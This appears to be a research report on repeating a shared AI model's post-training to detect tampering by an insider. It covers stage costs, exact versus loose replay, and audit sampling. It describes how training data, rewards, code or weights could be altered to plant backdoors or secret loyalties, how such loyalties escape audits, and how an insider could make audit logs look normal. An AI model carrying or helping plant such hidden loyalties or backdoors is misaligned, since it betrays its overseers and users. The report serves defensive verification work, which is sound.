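# Repeating only the post-training of a shared AI model to check for tampering

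## What post-training is, and why a second party would repeat it

Post-training is all the training that developers apply to a language model after pretraining, the long first phase in which the model learns from a very large body of text. It turns a model that continues text into one that follows instructions, declines some requests and keeps to a certain manner. Anyone with a copy of the pretrained model can repeat the post-training and compare the result with the original post-trained model. This could be useful when several parties, such as the member states of a joint AI project, share a model and one of them suspects that someone inside the project altered it.

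### How a model is made

During pretraining the model predicts, at each position in a text, the next token (a word or a piece of one). The training program compares the prediction with the token that actually follows and adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that set how strongly the parts of its network act on each other, so that the right token becomes a little more likely next time. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers, explains that nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct next tokens. Pretraining produces a base model and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

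A base model has learned a great deal but is awkward to use. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, shows how Llama 3.1 405B, a base model from Meta, continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights, and ends on the calendar of the year 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by post-training that same base model, answers the same words in two sentences, saying that Bush was president and that he served from January 2001 to January 2009. The base model already had the fact, and post-training changed how the model uses it.

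Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect example prompts and the answers the model should give, then train the model to predict those answers token by token, much as in pretraining. This teaches it the format of question and answer. Preference optimization then works on whole answers. People or other models compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a separate reward model on these judgements, then train the language model to produce answers that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO), now the common method, skips the reward model and trains directly on the pairs, making the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. In both methods, the model also gets examples of what to avoid, which SFT does not provide.

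In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own answers, a reward function scores them, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored highly. Lambert describes a newer variety for mathematics and programming, where a program can check whether an answer is right, so the score doesn't depend on human preferences. Bengio and colleagues note that developers typically alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specification.

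Safety training, which teaches the model what to refuse and how to behave under pressure, has no stage of its own. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) post-trained 150 small models with the published Tülu 3 method, which mixes safety examples into the SFT data. They followed this with a round of DPO and stopped before two further RL stages, which add no safety data. Another developer may divide the work differently. There may therefore be no single stage that one could guard against tampering and then trust the rest.

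A training run also leaves behind a recipe, checkpoints and a seed, which a second party can use. The recipe is the data, code, settings and order of stages that define the run. Checkpoints are snapshots of the weights that developers save at intervals, and the base model is the last checkpoint of pretraining. The seed is the number that fixes the random choices. For Chang and colleagues, the pretraining seed sets the initial weights and the order of the data, but the post-training seed sets only the order of the examples because the initial weights come from the base model.

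### An insider in a joint project

States might build a model together because none of them could afford it alone. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes such a partnership for mid-sized powers because the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, rate agreements to pool AI resources as already verifiable, because international institutions normally give their members enough information to prove that nobody is misusing the shared resources. That information can reassure members about money and chips but reveals little about the model's weights, so a member state could account for every chip-hour and still not know what the model has learned to do.

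Suppose several states send engineers to a shared laboratory. The laboratory pretrains a base model, gives each state a copy, and post-trains it into the official model. One of the staff is secretly working against the project, perhaps for one state's intelligence service or perhaps only for himself. In *AI Integrity*, a report on tampering with AI systems, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) consider such insiders a moderately likely threat. They worry about senior people, who can often override security controls, and about junior engineers, who handle the data and weights every day with little scrutiny.

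The insider has four things to work on: the data, the reward, the code and the weights.

Banerjee and Aarne regard data as the main route for tampering. An outsider can plant poisoned text on the open web, but can't know whether it will survive the filters and end up in pretraining. Post-training data is mostly private, so poisoning it tends to require inside access, which also lets the attacker study the filters and write examples that pass them. Banerjee and Aarne also suspect that developers vet post-training data less strictly than web text. In RL, an insider can change what the model learns by changing how answers are scored, without altering any examples.

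*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes "training" code that does no training and instead overwrites the weights with values that someone prepared beforehand and hid in the data. Banerjee and Aarne think crude changes to the weights are easier to spot, because setting weights to zero leaves zeros and adding random noise makes the model's error jump compared with the logged checkpoints. They are more concerned about an attacker who trains a poisoned model separately and substitutes it for the real one. To guard against this, they recommend signed checkpoints and checksums (short codes computed from a file that change when the file does).

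The insider's goal matters as much as the route. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage from subversion. Sabotage makes a model less intelligent, less able to act on its own, or needlessly expensive to run, and ordinary performance tests catch much of it. Subversion leaves the model capable but makes it serve someone else.

The mildest subversion is a general political slant, which evaluators can find by asking about sensitive subjects often enough. A backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present, is harder to find. For example, a coding model might write subtle security flaws only into what looks like government software. A secret loyalty may be the most serious subversion in the long run. It is an undisclosed disposition, deliberately trained in, to advance a particular actor's interests. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*,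 a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, gives an adversary state and an AI company executive as examples of such an actor. A secret loyalty can be narrow and wait for a trigger like any backdoor, but a sophisticated one needs no trigger because the model itself identifies opportunities to help the actor.

When Banerjee and Aarne wrote, they judged that models were not yet capable of that sophisticated form, but thought this might soon change. They add that the method of attack could be the same in both cases. Poisoned data that gives a weak model a simple bias might give a stronger one a loyalty that it pursues strategically.

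Searching the finished model for such things is unpromising. According to *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, researchers can already train openly available models to have secret loyalties that escape black-box audits, in which the auditor sees only the model's outputs. Examining the weights can reveal more, but it is hard when a model has hundreds of billions of them. More fundamentally, an auditor normally cannot tell whether a set of weights came from the data and code that supposedly produced it, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI.

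### The comparison and its two difficulties

The second party repeats the post-training to make another model that should behave the same as the first, then looks for places where their behavior differs. This way, it doesn't have to search a single model for something unknown.

In symbols, let $\theta_0$ be the weights of the base model, $R$ the recipe, $s$ the seed and $h$ the hardware and its software. Post-training is then a procedure $T$ that turns these into finished weights:

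$$\theta = T(\theta_0, R, s, h)$$

The official model should be $\theta_A = T(\theta_0, R, s_A, h_A)$. The second party computes $\theta_B = T(\theta_0, R, s_B, h_B)$ and measures a distance $D(\theta_A, \theta_B)$, such as how often the two models differ on whether to refuse a request. If an insider trained the official model with a different recipe $R'$, or changed the weights afterwards, $D$ may be larger than it is between two honest runs. If it is clearly larger, something in the first run needs explaining.

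A difference between the two models does not prove tampering. A bug, a wrong version of a data file or a late fix that nobody wrote down could also cause one. Still, investigators can often find out from a project's staff and logs why the two models treat a certain kind of request differently, but they usually can't find out that way whether anything is wrong anywhere in a model. The second model also helps against sabotage, because it indicates how good the official model should have been.

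Starting from the shared base model saves the second party the expense of pretraining and makes the comparison more precise. Chang and colleagues found that two models post-trained from the same base model failed on nearly the same jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), while models from two pretraining runs on the same data failed on noticeably different ones. A second party that repeated pretraining too would have to distinguish tampering from far more innocent variation.

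The first difficulty is that honest runs still vary. They may use different seeds, and even runs with the same seed can differ because chips working in parallel may add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. In a long run, these tiny differences can grow. Chang and colleagues pretrained one of their models twice more from the same seed and compared which jailbreaks worked on each model. The copies were barely more similar to the original than a model trained from a different seed was. Pretraining is much longer than post-training, so the effect should be smaller when only post-training is repeated. Baker and colleagues see two remedies: remove the sources of variation, possibly at considerable cost, or measure the variation and account for it statistically. The statistical remedy works only if honest variation is small enough not to hide the signs of cheating.

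The second difficulty is that both models inherit whatever is already in $\theta_0$, or in $R$ as the second party receives it. If the insider poisoned the SFT data and the second party copies that data, both models may end up with the same backdoor, and comparing them would not reveal it.

### What others have proposed

The closest technical relative of the check is Proof-of-Training-Steps, which Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025), in *PoTS*, designed with insiders expressly in mind. A trainer and an auditor start from the same checkpoint $W_t$. The trainer performs one step on a batch of data $d$, moving the weights against the gradient of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ by a step size $\eta$:

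$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta \, \nabla \mathcal{L}(W_t; d)$$

The trainer then hands over the new weights and the recipe, which here includes the batch, optimizer, loss function, seeds and, where it matters, the hardware and software. The auditor repeats the step for only the last layers of the network, which takes about a third of the time. If the distance between the two sets of weights exceeds a threshold, the auditor rejects the step. The auditor sets the threshold using its own randomized runs, so it allows for variation between honest runs.

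The experiments also suggest that an insider may need very little poisoned training to plant a backdoor. Seddik and colleagues took four models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, very small by current standards, and trained each for a single step on a batch in which 10% of the examples were poisoned to make the model refuse harmless requests whenever a trigger appeared. Refusal rates for such requests then ranged from about 16% to 56%, compared with at most 2.5% after a clean batch, though the results varied widely from trial to trial. The same amount of poisoning had little effect in three of the four models when the backdoor was meant to unlock forbidden answers. The protocol also establishes only that the trainer used the declared data, so it would not detect poisoned examples in the declared batch.

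Commercial work takes a similar approach. *ReplayAudit* (2026) describes a scheme for customers who pay someone else to fine-tune a model. The provider keeps sealed records, and the auditor replays selected stretches of the training. *OVIG* (2026) compares gradients and allows a margin for harmless numerical differences, because bit-for-bit replay is hard to deploy in training systems built for speed.

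Proposals for states come from the literature on verifying international AI agreements. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest re-running parts of a declared workload in a data centre that all sides trust, to help show that a country is not secretly training a large model. They say such a shared facility would be hard to achieve, and they expect most of the mechanisms they survey to need years of research first. Baker and colleagues describe a more specific procedure, in which a verifier picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random, repeats the training between them, and checks whether the result roughly matches the declared one. A forged record could also reproduce well, so further tests are meant to rule this out, such as checking that the order of the data was verifiably random.

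Banerjee and Aarne come closest to this purpose. They call for replicable training runs that outsiders can audit, and warn that auditors who cannot reproduce a run may struggle to rule out foul play. But they leave the method to further research and do not discuss a model owned by several states.

None of these works proposes that one member of a joint project repeat all of post-training to check for tampering by an insider, and there is no public record of a state having done so, with a shared model or with another state's. Evidence on how well it might work therefore has to come from studies of repeated training runs, from replay audits and from experiments on detecting backdoors, and applying any of it to a project between states is an extrapolation. A joint project should be easier in one respect. The proposal by Baker and colleagues needs elaborate secure hardware largely because rival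 states will not show each other their models, data and code, whereas the members of a joint project may already hold the base model and have a right to see the recipe.

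## Which stages to repeat, and what each costs

A member state that holds the base model and the recipe still has to pay for the computing. Post-training is cheap compared with pretraining for some models, but for others it now appears to cost more, so the state might reasonably repeat only part of it.

### What Olmo 3 cost

In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) published what they believe is the first breakdown of post-training costs by stage. It covers Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI with 7 billion or 32 billion parameters (7B and 32B). Each size has an Instruct variant, which follows instructions in the ordinary way, and a Think variant, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Both variants start from the same weights, which Morrison and colleagues call the shared base.

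Training the 32B shared base took 1,120,912 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics chip running for one hour). Turning it into Instruct took another 7,128 (0.6% as much), and turning it into Think took 96,561 (8.6%). Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that a comparable chip rents for $1.50 to $3 an hour. At that price, the base cost roughly $1.7 million to $3.4 million, Instruct $11,000 to $21,000, and Think $145,000 to $290,000. Any state could afford to repeat either post-training run the several times that a proper statistical test needs.

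The final runs break down as follows.

| Stage | 7B, GPU-hours | 32B, GPU-hours | 32B, electricity (MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared base** | | | |
| Pretraining | 234,475 | 1,050,287 | 1,422.7 |
| Mid-training | 4,848 | 29,058 | 40.5 |
| Long-context training | 4,781 | 23,497 | 26.6 |
| SFT on reasoning examples | 2,409 | 18,070 | 24.9 |
| **Think only** | | | |
| DPO | 286 | 661 | 0.5 |
| RL, updating the weights | 4,880 | 27,400 | 12.1 |
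| RL, generating answers | 4,880 | 68,500 | 85.8 |
| **Instruct only** | | | |
| SFT on instructions | 167 | 647 | 0.9 |
| DPO | 225 | 775 | 0.4 |
| RL, updating the weights | 472 | 2,853 | 0.8 |
| RL, generating answers | 3,305 | 2,853 | 3.6 |

Almost all of the difference between Think and Instruct comes from RL. One group of chips generates answers to the training problems, and another uses the scored answers to update the weights. The Think models' answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and some reached the limit of 32,768. For the 32B model, generating them used 87% of the electricity in Think's own post-training. The chips that update the weights sat idle about three quarters of the time, waiting for answers. Morrison and colleagues had already worked hard to reduce such waste, so a second party with less experience would probably do worse.

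### Where the base model ends

The 0.6% figure depends on what counts as the base model. Olmo 3's shared base had already gone through one stage of SFT, on examples of reasoning. The developers kept that stage for both variants because it made Instruct better at mathematics and programming without making its answers longer. But if the base model is the model before any training to follow instructions, this stage is part of post-training, and a second party would have to repeat it. For the 32B model, that would mean doing two runs with different learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the weights) and merging the results.

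Mid-training and long-context training are harder to classify as pretraining or post-training. Mid-training continues pretraining on a smaller, curated collection of text. In Olmo 3, each mid-training run used 100 billion tokens, compared with 6 trillion in pretraining. Long-context training teaches the model to handle longer documents. Cursor, which makes AI programming tools, used it to extend its coding model Composer 2 from sequences of about 32,000 tokens to about 256,000, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026).

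Both stages usually train the model to predict the next token, as pretraining does, which is a reason to leave them in the base. But if the curated text includes worked problems or conversations, mid-training already affects how the model answers people. Mid-training may also be convenient for an insider to tamper with, because someone on the staff chooses the collection and it is small enough for a modest number of added documents to matter.

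Moving the boundary changes the bill considerably. These figures follow from the 32B costs above:

| Last stage in the base | Instruct re-run, GPU-hours (share of base) | Think re-run, GPU-hours (share of base) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on reasoning examples | 7,128 (0.6%) | 96,561 (8.6%) |
| Long-context training | 25,198 (2.3%) | 114,631 (10.4%) |
| Pretraining | 77,753 (7.4%) | 167,186 (15.9%) |

Cursor's terms would cause the same confusion. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes a "continued pretraining" phase that ends with a short round of SFT on coding tasks. If the members of a joint project agreed to repeat "everything after pretraining", they could skip that SFT stage without realising it. They would be safer identifying a checkpoint by its checksum and listing every stage that follows.

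Starting from an earlier checkpoint also means that both models inherit less unchecked training. At Olmo 3's costs, there is a good case for starting from the end of pretraining, since even the Think re-run would then cost only $250,000 to $500,000.

### What the recipe saves, and what the data costs

Across both model sizes and both variants, the Allen Institute used about 1.78 million GPU-hours on SFT, DPO and RL, of which the final runs took only 138,000. Morrison and colleagues attribute the rest to development, meaning the trial settings, failed runs and comparisons that came before. Development took more than 91% of the computing in every post-training stage, including 97% for DPO, where the final runs are short but the developers tried many candidates.

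A second party that receives the full recipe can go straight to the final runs, though it will lose some time making the code work on its own machines. Without the recipe, it would have to search for settings itself, though probably not for the whole 1.78 million hours, since the Allen Institute was trying to find the best model it could and the second party only needs a similar one. Companies' spending shows a comparable pattern. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's research computing budget in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax over slightly later periods. Those shares include pretraining and have wide margins of error, but they suggest that knowing what works is worth several times the cost of the final runs.

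The recipe includes the training data, which took a lot of computation to make. The Olmo 3 team used the Frontier supercomputer to generate synthetic examples for SFT and DPO, and to discard RL problems that the model already solved too often to learn much from. This took about 4.9 million GPU-hours on AMD's MI250X chips. One can't simply add these to the other GPU-hours, which came from Nvidia's H100, because Morrison and colleagues count the two processors in each MI250X separately. Each of those processors draws about 200 watts, compared with about 600 for an H100.

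Electricity allows a fairer comparison. With Morrison and colleagues' conversion factors, generating the data took about 2,030 MWh. All the final runs together, including pretraining, took 1,947 MWh. Regenerating the data would therefore take a second party about 14 times as much electricity as post-training itself, and more than it would save by not repeating pretraining. Copying the official data uses far less electricity, but it also copies any poison in the data. A second party could compromise by copying most of the data and regenerating a random sample, to check whether the official examples look like what the declared method produces.

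### When post-training costs more than pretraining

Post-training can take a lot of compute, and Composer 2.5, the successor to Composer 2, is the clearest example. Cursor built it from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and states that 85% of Composer 2.5's compute went into additional training and RL. If the total includes the compute Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, as the wording suggests, the later training used almost six times as much compute as the base model, and a second party starting from Kimi K2.5 would save only 15% of the total.

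Cursor doesn't separate RL from continued pretraining, so RL's share could be well below 85%. The company also had an unusual incentive, since it got its base model for free and could spend its whole budget on later training. A joint project that pays for its own pretraining might divide its money differently.

For the largest developers, the disclosed figures are less specific. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that Anthropic has clarified that this count includes RL. This gives an upper limit on the total but doesn't separate pretraining from RL. Anthropic also spent $8.9 billion on computing in half a year, most of it on research and development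 and less than a third on serving customers, according to Downing's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Research and development covers far more than RL, so these figures don't show RL's share either.

*Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) includes a chart by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis of how the combined compute of Anthropic and OpenAI is divided. Between the start of 2024 and the end of 2026, the share going to post-training and RL rises from 5% to 55%, while pretraining falls from 67% to 7%. The figures for the later quarters are projections or estimates. In June 2025, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and Kourabi, 2025), an article from the same firm, still described spending on RL as "generally small" beside pretraining.

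Repeating one model's post-training probably takes less than eight times as much compute as repeating its pretraining. The chart's eight-to-one ratio covers everything Anthropic and OpenAI do, including experiments, which inflate post-training more than pretraining. In Olmo 3, counting development, post-training used 44% as much compute as pretraining, but in the final runs it used only 11% as much. If experiments inflated the two companies' ratio by the same factor of four, the ratio without them would be about two to one. This is a crude correction based on a small open project, but even with it, repeating post-training would take more compute than repeating pretraining.

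Developers can also build several releases on one base model. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o. A state that wants to check every release must then pay to repeat the post-training for each one, even though there was no new pretraining.

To see what this could mean in money, take a model trained with $10^{26}$ operations and suppose that half of them went into RL. Denain and Wu convert operations into chip time with the formula

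$$\text{GPU-hours} = \frac{\text{operations}}{\text{peak speed} \times \text{utilisation} \times 3600}$$

where the peak speed of their reference chip, Nvidia's H800, is $9.89 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed the chip actually achieves. It is lower in RL because generating text uses chips less efficiently than ordinary training does. At 10%, which is within the ranges Denain and Wu assume for RL, the $5 \times 10^{25}$ operations would take about 140 million GPU-hours and cost $210 million to $420 million. The same number of operations in pretraining, at 25% utilisation, would take 56 million. A share of RL measured in operations therefore understates its share of the bill.

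Larger projects may also have reason to give RL a larger share of their compute. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which small models were trained on chess games and then with RL on chess puzzles, with different divisions of compute between the two stages. For a model of 20 million parameters, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. Chess models this small are weak evidence about a frontier model, but the trend agrees with the SemiAnalysis estimates. Lambert, who has worked on open post-training for years, expects complete post-training at the frontier to become too expensive for most outsiders, much as pretraining already was in early 2023.

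### Choosing the stages

Each stage starts from the weights that the previous one produced, so if the second party skips an early stage, it has to start from the official checkpoint after that stage and trust it. If it skips the last stage, it has to compare its model with the official checkpoint from before that stage, which leaves the finished model partly unchecked.

SFT is the stage to repeat first, because recipes like Tülu 3 put their safety examples there. For the 32B Olmo models, it took 647 GPU-hours on instructions and 18,070 on reasoning examples, which together cost at most about $56,000. If the second party skipped SFT, it would rely on the official project for the behaviour it most wants to check, and every later stage of its own run would inherit that dependence.

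There is little reason to omit DPO, which takes 661 or 775 GPU-hours and costs less than $2,500 for either 32B model. DPO changes which of several plausible answers the model prefers, so someone could make it favour one member state's position by relabelling a few preference pairs. Omitting DPO would also leave the second party's model at an earlier stage than the official one, so some differences between them would reflect only the missing training.

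A state should repeat the safety training as part of the full data mixture, because the other data can weaken what the model learns from the safety examples. Training on the safety data alone would be faster, and it would show whether the declared examples teach roughly the refusals that the official model has. But it would miss any tampering with the coding examples, which are a more likely target for an insider who wants security flaws in government software.

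RL is the hardest stage to decide on. In Olmo 3, it raised scores over the DPO models by 8 to 13 points on instruction following and 5 to 6 points on complex reasoning. Radar Digital gives a similar example from Anthropic's data. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss (a measure of how well a model predicts text), but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of capabilities. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that during RL models learn to be helpful, honest and harmless as well as to write code. In such a recipe, unlike in Tülu 3, skipping RL also skips part of the safety training.

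RL also produces behavior that nobody planned. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes how the model, asked to rebuild a deleted feature, found a leftover cache file and reconstructed a missing piece of the code from it. A second model that never went through RL would probably not have learned such tricks, so comparing it with the finished official model would reveal many innocent differences, which could easily obscure tampering.

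For a model like Olmo 3, the second party should repeat everything. If a model's RL is very expensive, a reasonable plan is to repeat SFT and DPO, including all their safety data, and compare the result with the official checkpoint from just before RL. For Olmo 3 Think, starting after long-context training, this would take 18,731 GPU-hours instead of 114,631. But an insider who knows the plan can tamper with the reward instead, or change the weights after RL has finished.

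Some partial check on RL is therefore worth paying for. The second party could replay randomly chosen stretches between official checkpoints, as Baker and colleagues propose for training in general, or run a shortened version of the whole stage. Shen and colleagues offer some reason to think that a short run would recover much of the ability. Before their chess models reached a plateau, the score $R$ rose with the logarithm of RL compute $C$:

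$$R(C) = R_{\text{ref}} + B\,(\log_{10} C - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $R_{\text{ref}}$ is the score at a reference amount of compute $C_{\text{ref}}$, and $B$ is the gain from each tenfold increase. A run with a tenth of the compute would score $B$ lower and cost 90% less. But the formula predicts only the average score. On hard puzzles, RL sometimes brought out correct moves that the model had almost never made before, and sometimes strengthened wrong ones. A short run could come close to the official model's score and still lack behaviour that appears late in training.

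Newer recipes may not have a single point before RL where the repeat could start. Lambert describes a method, used in DeepSeek V4 and other 2026 models, in which developers first train several specialist models, each with its own SFT and RL, and then train one final model to imitate them. A second party could reuse the official specialists and repeat only the last step, but a tampered specialist would pass on what it had learned. It would be better to retrain at least the specialists most relevant to the suspected tampering, such as the one for programming.

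Sometimes even a state with unlimited computing power could not repeat a post-training stage independently. Cursor, for example, trains Composer partly on real users' reactions and releases an updated checkpoint several times a day. A state repeating such training couldn't get the same people to react again to the same answers, so it would have to use the project's own record of their reactions.

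## How closely the second run should copy the first

After choosing which stages to repeat, the second party has to decide how closely to copy them. An exact replay reproduces every number in the run bit for bit. A same-recipe re-run keeps the recipe but uses a new random seed or different hardware. In an own-recipe re-run, the second party takes only the shared base model and the project's written specification, and does the post-training with its own data and methods.

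The procedure $T(\theta_0, R, s, h)$ takes as inputs the base model, the recipe, the seed, and the hardware with its software. An exact replay keeps all four the same. A same-recipe re-run changes $s$ or $h$, and an own-recipe re-run also changes $R$. The table compares the three. The run-to-run spread is how far apart honest same-recipe re-runs lie on a given measure.

| | Exact replay | Same-recipe re-run | Own-recipe re-run |
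|---|---|---|---|
| **What the project must hand over** | Base model, recipe, seed, exact software versions, checkpoints or their hashes, and for RL a log of the answers | Base model and recipe | Base model and written specification |
| **What a match proves** | The official weights follow from the declared recipe | On the measures used, the official model behaves as the declared recipe normally makes a model behave | On the measures used, two different recipes lead to the same behaviour |
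| **What a mismatch proves** | The run departed from its record, through tampering, a bug or a gap in the record | The same, but only if the difference exceeds the run-to-run spread | The two recipes have different effects, for reasons that may be innocent |
| **Tampering it can catch** | Undeclared data, altered code, and edited or substituted weights, however small the change | The same kinds if they visibly change behaviour, and altered software or chips if the second party uses different ones | All of these, and poison in the declared data or reward, if they visibly change behaviour |

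### What a closer copy gains and loses

Suppose an insider wants the official model to write weak encryption code for one ministry, and slips a few hundred training examples into the SFT run without listing them in the declared data. In an exact replay, the weights will diverge from the official ones at the first step that used one of those examples, so investigators can detect the tampering without guessing the trigger. A same-recipe re-run would produce a model without the backdoor, but its weights would differ from the official ones even if nobody had tampered with the data. Investigators would have to compare the models' behaviour, and would notice the backdoor only if they happened to ask for encryption code for that ministry.

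Now suppose he adds the examples to the official data set before anyone declares it. The exact replay reproduces the official weights, including the backdoor, so the match could falsely reassure people. A same-recipe re-run probably learns the backdoor too. Only an own-recipe re-run leaves it out, but investigators then have to find the trigger among the innocent differences between the two recipes.

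A second run can't expose a fault in anything it copies, and everything it doesn't copy adds legitimate differences that can hide a fault. This is a reason to combine a very close copy with a very loose one. The same-recipe re-run falls between them, as it is less sensitive to faults than the close copy and less independent of the first run than the loose one.

Following the recipe without replaying it exactly is easier, and it also lets the second party use a different training library. An exact replay normally needs the same software on the same type of chip, so if the insider altered a library that both parties install, both runs will contain the alteration. Using a different library avoids this.

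### The precedent of compiling a compiler twice

Programmers have dealt with a similar problem. A compiler translates human-readable source code into an executable, which computers run and people mostly can't read. In a 1984 lecture, the computer scientist Ken Thompson described how to alter a compiler so that it inserts a back door whenever it compiles the login program, and reinserts the alteration whenever it compiles a new version of itself. The attacker can then delete every trace of the attack from the source code, and recompiling that source with the altered compiler will still reproduce the attack.

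David A. Wheeler proposed a countermeasure, diverse double-compiling, in a 2005 paper and generalised it in a 2009 dissertation. Let $A$ be the suspect compiler and $s_A$ its source code. Let $s_P$ be the source code of its parent, the compiler that supposedly produced $A$ (often an earlier version). The checker also needs a second compiler $T$ from somewhere else. As described by Wheeler, in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, the procedure is:

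1. Compile $s_P$ with $T$. This gives a new executable of the parent compiler.
2. Compile $s_A$ with that new parent. This gives a new executable $A'$ of the suspect compiler.
3. Compare $A'$ with $A$, bit for bit.

Writing $c(x, y)$ for the result of compiling source $x$ with compiler $y$, the check is whether

$$c(s_A,\, c(s_P, T)) = A$$

Wheeler's method allows for the fact that different compilers normally produce different executables from the same source. The new parent and the original parent will differ as files, but they are the same program, so they should write the same output when they compile the same source $s_A$. This requires the parent compiler to be deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output, though $T$ doesn't have to be. If $A'$ and $A$ are identical, then $A$ corresponds to its source, unless someone planted a matching attack in $T$. The checker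 can choose $T$ after the attack, or write it specially, so the attacker would have to guess which compilers to corrupt. Wheeler demonstrated the method on four compilers, including a deliberately corrupted one and the widely used GCC.

In a different method, several teams independently write a program from the same specification, and a vote decides between the programs' outputs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson found in a 1986 test that when one program failed on an input, the others were more likely than chance to fail on it too. Perhaps some parts of a specification are hard, and different people make mistakes in the same places. Independently written programs may also give different outputs without any being wrong, wherever the specification allows more than one answer. Diverse double-compiling largely avoids both problems, because there is one source text to compile and one right answer.

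A re-run in which the second team uses its own recipe resembles the independently written versions and has the same weaknesses. Both teams might download the same poisoned public data set or use the same outside model to write their training examples. A specification that says "be even-handed about the member states" can also be interpreted in many ways.

Exact replay is closer to diverse double-compiling. The recipe corresponds to the source code, the training software and chips to the compiler, and the finished weights to the executable. The analogy weakens if training is not deterministic, because $A'$ and $A$ would then differ even if everyone were honest, and the second party would have to compare behaviour instead. Even with deterministic training, the analogy is imperfect. Wheeler's method gets identical output from different tools, so it is both exact and independent, but a different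 training library or chip usually rounds differently, which changes the weights. The second party must therefore usually give up either exactness or independence.

A match also means less in training than in compiling. Diverse double-compiling shows only that the executable corresponds to the source, so someone still has to read the source. Wheeler gives the example of Microsoft's Visual Studio, which was found in 2016 to be quietly adding telemetry calls to the programs it compiled. The method would not normally detect this. Programmers know how to read source code, but a training recipe is harder to check because it includes a great many examples, and each poisoned one may look harmless by itself.

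In software, a checker should rebuild the executable exactly as its makers claim to have built it before trying a second compiler. This often fails because organisations don't record every option and file version. A joint project could likewise replay a short stretch of its own training before anyone suspects tampering. If it can't reproduce its own numbers, a later mismatch will give the member states only weak evidence of tampering.

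### Exact replay of fine-tuning

*ReplayAudit* gives a detailed procedure for exact replay when a client pays an untrusted provider to fine-tune a model. It uses LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains small additional matrices and leaves the base weights unchanged.

Before training, the client and the provider commit to the base model, settings and data by fixing their hashes, which serve as checksums. During training, the provider writes a record of every step, with hashes of the state before and after it, the batch of examples, and figures such as the loss. Each record includes a hash of the previous one, so nobody can change an early record without changing all the later ones. The provider also saves a checkpoint every few steps. Besides the weights, each checkpoint has to include the optimizer's running averages, the state of the random number generator, and the positions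 in the data and in the learning-rate schedule. Without these, a replay could drift from the original even without tampering.

When training ends, the provider seals the records by handing over a final hash that covers all of them. The auditor chooses which steps to check only after this. In the full design, the choice depends on a random value that a public service publishes after the sealing, so neither side can influence it. The prototype generated its random numbers locally instead. For each chosen step, the provider hands over the nearest earlier checkpoint and the batches that follow it. The auditor recomputes the training up to that step and requires exact agreement, since an attacker could hide a series of small changes inside any tolerance.

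If $k$ of the $N$ steps are bad and the auditor checks $s$ steps at random, the probability of catching at least one is

$$P_{\text{detect}} = 1 - \frac{\binom{N-k}{s}}{\binom{N}{s}}$$

Checking a random sample of steps misses the bad ones if every step in the sample is good. Checking 10 of 200 steps has a 5% chance of catching at least one bad step if 1 is bad, 23% if 5 are bad, and 41% if 10 are bad.

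This may be enough for a client who worries about a provider skipping work, since a provider has to skip many steps to save much money. It is poor protection against a backdoor, because a single poisoned step was enough to plant one in small models in the Proof-of-Training-Steps experiments described earlier. With one bad step, the probability of checking it is $s/N$, so a 90% chance would take 180 checks out of 200. The auditor's actual chance is somewhat higher than this formula gives, because the auditor also recomputes the steps between the checkpoint and the chosen step. With five bad steps and a checkpoint every five steps, ten random checks covered at least one bad step 55% of the time.

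*ReplayAudit* also tests whether an auditor can do better by concentrating on steps with unusual figures. On a 7B model, the most unusual-looking 15% of steps included 9 of the 15 steps with a falsified learning rate, but only 1 of the 15 in which the provider had skipped the update. In tests of auditing time on a 1.5B model, concentrating on unusual steps cut the time by 49% and 67% in two cases of falsified learning rates, but raised it by 38% for skipped updates. An insider who writes the records can also make the figures look normal. A state should therefore choose which steps to check at random or, better, replay every step.

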